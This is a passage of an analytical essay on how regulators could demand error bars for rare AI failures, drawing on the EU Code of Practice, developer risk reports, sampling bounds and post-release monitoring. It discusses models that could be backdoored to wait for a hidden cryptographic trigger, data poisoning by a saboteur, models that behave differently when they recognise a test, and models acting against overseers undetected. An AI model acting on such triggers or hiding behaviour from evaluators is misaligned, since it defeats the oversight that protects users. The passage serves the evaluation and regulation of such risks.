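His other objection concerns cues that no tester can produce. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that a security company published as a challenge, and nobody has publicly found its two prime factors. A model could behave well until it receives a prompt that contains them. The factors wouldn't need to be stored in the model, since it could check them by multiplying them together. No search would find this prompt, and a method that treated the digits as random would put its probability far below 10⁻³⁰⁰. The real probability depends on when somebody factors the number and whether the factors then reach the model, so a safety assessor would have to forecast progress in computing to estimate it.

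ARC anticipated such cues in 2024, when it mentioned a model that waits for the solution to a cryptographic puzzle. It answered that the estimate doesn't have to use more information than the model has. If the model waits for the factors because it expects someone to publish them, training put that expectation somewhere in the network, and a method that follows the training closely enough should be able to recover it. If the model assigns publication a 10% chance, the estimated probability of catastrophe would be about 10%, which would be an obvious warning. If the model has no reason to expect the factors, they are a very poor cue for it to wait for.

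This is a good answer for a model that plans its own deception, but nobody has a method that can recover such expectations from a trained network. The answer also doesn't cover a saboteur who plants the cue. Someone who tampered with the training data could multiply two secret primes and use the product in place of RSA-2048. Only the saboteur would know when the factors were going to appear. Wu and colleagues expect that estimates for networks chosen by an adversary will require information about how the adversary chose them, which a saboteur is unlikely to provide. Even without a saboteur, matching the model's information is enough to detect a plan but may not give the right failure rate. A safety case has to cover the inputs users actually send, and the model's expectations about those inputs can be wrong.

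The same difficulty arises when a model behaves differently because it recognises a test. The harmful requests that Angell and colleagues used come from a public collection, so a capable model might well identify them. An accurate estimate from those prompts would then describe how the model behaves when it believes that someone is checking. Wu and Hilton suggest choosing an input distribution wide enough to give every possible real input at least some probability. If a share w of that wide distribution matches real use, then

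P(failure in real use) ≤ P(failure over the wide distribution) / w.

If w is one in 1,000, a claim of 10⁻⁹ for real use requires an estimate below 10⁻¹² for the wide distribution. A wider distribution is more likely to include the cues that matter, but it also lowers w, so the developer needs an even smaller estimate, which is harder to check.

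## Frontier AI rules: what error bars a regulator could demand

Regulators have to decide what evidence to accept about language models while the methods for estimating rare failures are still experimental. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, reviewed the European Union's AI Act, Chinese regulations, a Council of Europe treaty and the voluntary risk framework of NIST, the US standards agency. None of them sets a numerical level of acceptable risk or provides a method for checking whether a system meets one.

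### What the European Code requires

The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice from July 2025, sets out one way to comply. The experts who led the drafting assumed that the duties would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. Every signatory must consider four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, loss of human control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of people.

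For each risk, signatories must "estimate the probability and severity of harm". The estimates "may be quantitative, semi-quantitative, and/or qualitative", so a developer can comply without calculating a probability. Acceptable formats include a score of "moderate", a table entry such as "probability: unlikely", and a percentage range paired with a range of damage in euros.

Developers also set their own criteria for acceptable risk. For the four compulsory risks, they must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. They may include risk estimates in these definitions and must explain why the tiers keep the risk acceptable.

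Developers also have to leave a safety margin that is "appropriate for the systemic risk". It must allow for improvements in the model after the assessment, tests that failed to bring out all of the model's capabilities, and safeguards that someone gets around. It must also take into account the "historical accuracy of similar assessments", which comes close to an allowance for argument error. The Code doesn't specify the size of the margin. A developer can apply one to a test score, for example by acting when a model comes within ten points of a tier, but it is hard to say what a margin around a rating of "moderate" would be.

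The Code is stricter about what developers must do after the assessment. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary. Before release, the developer must normally send the EU's AI Office a detailed justification, including the foreseeable conditions under which it would stop being valid. The developer must update the justification if something seriously undermines it and, for the most capable models, usually at least every six months. Together these duties amount to something like a safety case, but the developer can give the probability in words instead of as a number.

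### What developers report

Anthropic has rated the most serious risks in words. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) described the risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". In August 2026 the company raised its rating to "low" after cybersecurity incidents (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Anthropic later explained in a system card, the safety document that accompanies a model, that the change reflected greater uncertainty. The word "low" therefore covers both the chance of a catastrophe and the company's uncertainty about that chance. A probability with error bars would show them separately.

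Anthropic's August report resembles a fault tree without numbers. It divides the risk from misalignment (a model pursuing aims that its developers did not intend) into several kinds, and treats each as a product of probabilities. But it rates these probabilities in words such as "low" and "somewhat low", which can't be multiplied. Three "low" factors give one in 1,000 if "low" means 10%, but one in a million if it means 1%. Several ratings also rely on the same belief, that the models are unlikely to be able to act against their overseers without leaving evidence. If this belief is wrong, many of the factors are too low at once, as in a common-cause failure.

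Anthropic gave the same "low" rating in November 2026 to Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are one model with different safeguards. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), both versions said they suspected they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model did. The company accepts that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

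OpenAI classifies models by capability. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes the model as the company's first to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. These conditions describe what the model can do, but the probability of a disaster also depends on who uses it and how well the safeguards work. Google DeepMind's safety framework similarly relies on "critical capability levels".

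Error bars do appear where developers have something to measure. One of Anthropic's thresholds is a doubling of the pace of AI progress. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, cites an estimate that AI had sped up progress 1.88 times, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28. In 32 of 100 repeated fits, the estimated speedup was 2 or more. Anthropic judged that its new model did not double the pace, and thezvi objected that nobody could rule out a doubling on those figures. The day after the release, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models.

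A regulator would have to decide in advance how to treat an estimate that is below the limit but whose interval extends above it. If developers must act only when the best estimate reaches 2, a developer with an estimate of 1.88 need not do anything, but if the whole interval has to be below 2, the same developer must apply the safeguards. Using the whole interval also gives developers a reason to measure more precisely, since a narrower interval is more likely to stay below the limit.

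### The dispute over numerical limits

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) distinguishes capability thresholds from risk thresholds. A capability threshold limits what a model can do, such as give useful instructions for making a biological weapon, without extra safeguards. A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm, as the airliner target of 10⁻⁹ does. In the British nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million.

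In principle, Koessler and colleagues prefer risk thresholds, because capability is only a proxy for the harm society cares about. A limit in deaths or money would also let regulators treat cyberattacks and biological weapons consistently. A company that has to commit to the limit beforehand can't decide what is acceptable after seeing the estimate.

Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them, mainly because nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably. There have been few incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which have intelligence about terrorists and society's weak points. Developers would therefore use a risk threshold to work out which capabilities are too dangerous, then mainly test for those.

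Suppose a regulator will tolerate an extra 0.01% chance per year of a successful biological attack, and that ten groups a year might attempt one. A model could then be allowed to raise each group's chance of success by at most about one in 100,000. If there are 100 such groups, the limit for each is ten times stricter, and no test of the model can show how many groups there are.

The OECD blog post *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes a discussion at the 2025 AI Action Summit in Paris between AI developers, officials and people from the nuclear and aviation industries. It lists reasons why precise limits like those used in the two industries would be hard to set for AI: the most advanced models are new, keep changing and have little accident history, and people can use them for almost anything. Some participants replied that nuclear power was also new when people first discussed its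 thresholds.

That reply has some force, because the 1975 core-melt estimate was, by most counts, within a factor of five of the later record despite its faults. But the analysts had failure rates for pumps and valves and knew how the parts of a reactor fitted together, while nobody has comparable information about the parts of a language model.

The comparison with aviation is even weaker, because regulators never applied the 10⁻⁹ limit to software errors, which are the closest thing in an airliner to a fault in a language model. Levy and Perl nevertheless cite flight software as part of their evidence that numerical limits can work for highly complex systems.

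If regulators require a figure, companies might also produce whatever number they need. Koessler and colleagues warn that the uncertainty of the estimates would let them do this "with an added veneer of plausibility". NASA's managers produced such a number for the Shuttle. One remedy is to split a risk into steps and have a different person estimate each. For a biological attack, the steps could be the idea, acquiring the organism, growing it, preparing it for use and releasing it. This makes deliberate bias harder, but honest errors can still multiply. If all five assessors underestimate the probability of their step by a factor of three, the product is too low by a factor of 243.

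Avoiding numbers doesn't solve the problem, because a company can also describe the risk in convenient words. thezvi complains that Anthropic has not made clear what test results would have put its model over the next biological threshold. Numbers are easier to check than words only if they aren't too low. A claimed failure rate of one in a million could be shown wrong after a few million conversations, but the same check on a claim of one in a trillion would take about eight years at a billion conversations a day.

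### A certificate for a stated failure limit

Levy and Perl want a public authority to set δ, the highest acceptable failure probability, and ε, the range of inputs to which the limit applies. Engineers would only do the measuring. They compare the authority's choice to setting a speed limit, which society does knowing that some people will still die on the roads. The developer would then have to show that an upper bound on the failure rate is no higher than δ.

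Their example is a camera system that brakes a car when it sees a pedestrian. The range ε covers glare, scratches on the lens and electronic noise, up to stated amounts. The developer calculates the bound with two existing statistical tools, RoMA and gRoMA, which need no access to the network's weights:

1. Draw a random set of pedestrian pictures that the network classifies correctly.
2. Make many randomly altered copies of each picture, within ε, and run the network on them.
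3. Record the network's confidence in its highest-scoring wrong answer for each copy.
4. Check whether these scores follow a bell curve. If they don't, rescale them with a standard formula and check again.
5. Use the curve to calculate the chance that an altered copy of that picture fools the network.
6. Average the results for all the pictures, and add a margin for the luck of the draw.

The margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a general formula for how far a sample average can stray from the true one. For 99% confidence with n pictures, it is

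√(ln 100 / 2n).

With 10,000 pictures, the margin is 1.5%. Levy and Perl use a limit of 10⁻⁹ in their example and note that the developer can calculate the necessary sample in advance, but they don't calculate it. Even if the average in step 6 were zero, the developer would need about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ pictures, which would take 73,000 years at a million pictures a second. Counting failures would require about 4.6 billion tests without a failure. That is far fewer because, unlike Hoeffding's formula, this method accounts for failures being rare. The limit is also per hour of driving, while the procedure gives a probability per picture. If the camera takes ten pictures a second and any single mistake counts, the limit per picture would have to be about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴.

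The margin covers only the choice of pictures, not errors in the bell curve, which matter most in the far tail. Researchers have compared RoMA with exact calculations on the small ACAS Xu networks, and its probabilities were within 1% of the true ones. In a test on language models with typing errors, where the failure rate was about 6%, the estimates were within 0.17 percentage points. That is good accuracy for a failure rate that high, but an error of that size is 1.7 million times a limit of 10⁻⁹, so these checks don't support a claim that low.

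The certificate doesn't cover deliberate attacks or conditions beyond ε, such as extreme weather that the authority didn't include. It also leaves out pedestrians that the network misses even in a clean picture, because the procedure starts with pictures that the network gets right. Random alterations can easily miss a small region of inputs where the network fails badly. Levy and Perl warn that this last problem could lead to a certificate for an unsafe system.

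Language models are harder to certify this way. When the researchers introduced random typing errors, the scores often failed the bell-curve test even after rescaling, which removes the formal guarantee. Levy and Perl suggest narrowing ε to a kind of change that passes, such as replacing words with others of similar meaning. The developer would then be choosing ε to pass the test, even though users will still make typing errors. The other option is to check every possible input, which is feasible only in very small cases.

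The braking example illustrates the method but has no measured results, and the method is far from able to certify a probability as low as 10⁻⁹. The division of labour is still a good idea. The authority has to announce the limit before anyone knows the test result, an outside body can repeat the test, and each new version of the system needs a new certificate.

### Three million conversations without a failure

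For a language model, a regulator could start with ordinary sampling. Suppose a developer defines a failure, draws three million conversations at random from those its users have, and finds no failures. With 95% confidence, the failure rate is below

3 / 3,000,000 = 10⁻⁶.

At a billion conversations a day, a rate of one in a million would mean 1,000 failures a day. Larger samples lower the ceiling in proportion:

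| Sampled conversations without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures still possible at a billion conversations a day |
|---|---|---|
| 3 million | 10⁻⁶ | 1,000 a day |
| 3 billion | 10⁻⁹ | 1 a day |
| 1.1 trillion | 2.7 × 10⁻¹² | 1 a year |

Raising the confidence level requires far fewer additional test conversations than lowering the bound on the failure rate. To support a bound of one in a million with 99.9% confidence instead of 95%, the developer needs 6.9 million conversations without a failure instead of three million.

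The true number of failures could be zero, and whether 1,000 a day would be tolerable depends on what they are. A thousand rude answers would do little damage, but 1,000 answers a day that gave someone useful help with a weapon would add up to 365,000 a year. The safety case sketch by Buhl and colleagues set a limit of one in ten million per year on the probability of causing an event that kills 1,000 people. To meet that limit with this interval alone, the developer would have to show that each failure has a probability below about 3 × 10⁻¹³ of leading to such an event. Sampling conversations can't provide that figure, because it depends on what people do with the answers.

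### What a regulator could add

The interval means little unless the developer has declared, before testing, exactly what counts as a failure, which detector will be used to identify it, and which users, languages and tools the sample represents. A regulator could then tell if the developer had dropped awkward cases after seeing the results, or had tested only the mildest wording of each harmful request. Sampling from real conversations would also make it harder for a model to recognise a test. Before release, the developer would have to use conversations with an earlier model, which may differ from those users have with the new one.

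The main drawbacks concern privacy and flexibility. Somebody has to process users' conversations, and the declaration goes out of date when people start using the model differently. A developer might also train the model to avoid only the declared failures. The regulator could reduce that problem by publishing the definition and keeping the test conversations secret.

An allowance for argument error would apply when a developer claims a rate below what sampling can support. Suppose a new estimation method gives 10⁻¹², while sampling supports only 10⁻⁶. If the regulator assumes a one-in-20 chance that the method is unsound, and uses the sampling bound in that case, the rate becomes about 5 × 10⁻⁸. At a billion conversations a day, that means 50 failures a day instead of one about every three years. The allowance would raise very low estimates that depend on a single unproven method. But nobody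 knows whether one in 20 is right, so developers and regulators would argue about it. A fixed default would shorten the argument, and the regulator could revise it as it learned how accurate earlier assessments had been.

A regulator could also set a claim limit, as British nuclear regulators do for computer-based protection systems. It might refuse to credit any single safeguard with a failure rate below one in 10,000, whatever the developer calculated. Companies would gain nothing by inventing a lower rate. To meet a stricter target, they would need another safeguard that fails for different reasons.

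Anthropic already has a second safeguard in Fable 5.2, where separate classifiers block most high-risk cybersecurity and biology requests and an older model answers instead. A proof could help here too, because engineers might prove that every answer passes through the filter before reaching a user, even though they can't prove that the model is harmless.

Each extra filter also blocks some legitimate work. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than the previous version in early testing, with safeguards that Anthropic considers equally robust, so many of the earlier blocks were presumably unnecessary. Two filters trained on the same data may also miss the same requests.

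Regulators could test an estimation method on models whose failure rates they already know. For example, they could train a small model to fail only when a prompt contains three particular words, then draw test prompts in which each word appears independently with probability 1 in 10,000. The failure rate would be 10⁻¹² by construction, so they wouldn't need trillions of samples to establish it. A method that estimated 10⁻²⁰ would fail the test.

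Tests in which regulators plant failures would catch biased methods and methods that report zero when their search finds nothing. The tests would require computing time and skilled staff, and developers might tune their methods to the kinds of failure regulators tend to plant. Failures that arise by accident in training might also be much harder to find than planted ones, so passing a test is weaker evidence than failing it.

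A second, independent estimate would show how much the estimate depends on who produces it. If two estimates for an AI model differed by a factor of 1,000, as estimates for the same industrial plant often have, the regulator could use the higher one until somebody explained the gap. Averaging them would be a mistake because the result would depend heavily on the type of average used, as it did for the control rods in the 1975 reactor study.

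The Code already provides for some outside testing, and three organisations tested the model behind Fable 5.2 before release. A full second estimate would take more time and much more access to company secrets, and it could repeat the first estimate's mistakes if both teams used the same test results or the same theory of how models fail. Koessler and colleagues think regulators may have to make their own estimates, which requires expertise. The experts who led the drafting of the Code supported a proposal to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people.

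Monitoring after release can catch errors that all the earlier checks missed, provided the regulator can withdraw approval. Suppose it has approved a model at one failure per million conversations, and a monitor checks three million conversations a day. If the model fails at exactly the approved rate, the monitor should find about three failures a day. The regulator could suspend approval after any day with ten or more failures. At the approved rate, this would cause a false alarm only about once every two and a half years.

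The European Commission's Code contains parts of such a system. Developers must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning that their model was involved, and a death within ten days. But they normally decide for themselves whether the risk is still acceptable, and the Code doesn't set a number of failures after which a model must be withdrawn automatically. An automatic rule would be expensive for businesses that depend on the model, and would put the regulator under pressure to set a high limit.

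Monitoring works best for failures that are frequent and individually small. It can't make up for a wrong estimate if the first failure is a catastrophe. It also can't cover copies of a model that people run on their own computers, so if a developer has published the weights, withdrawing approval can at most stop new downloads.
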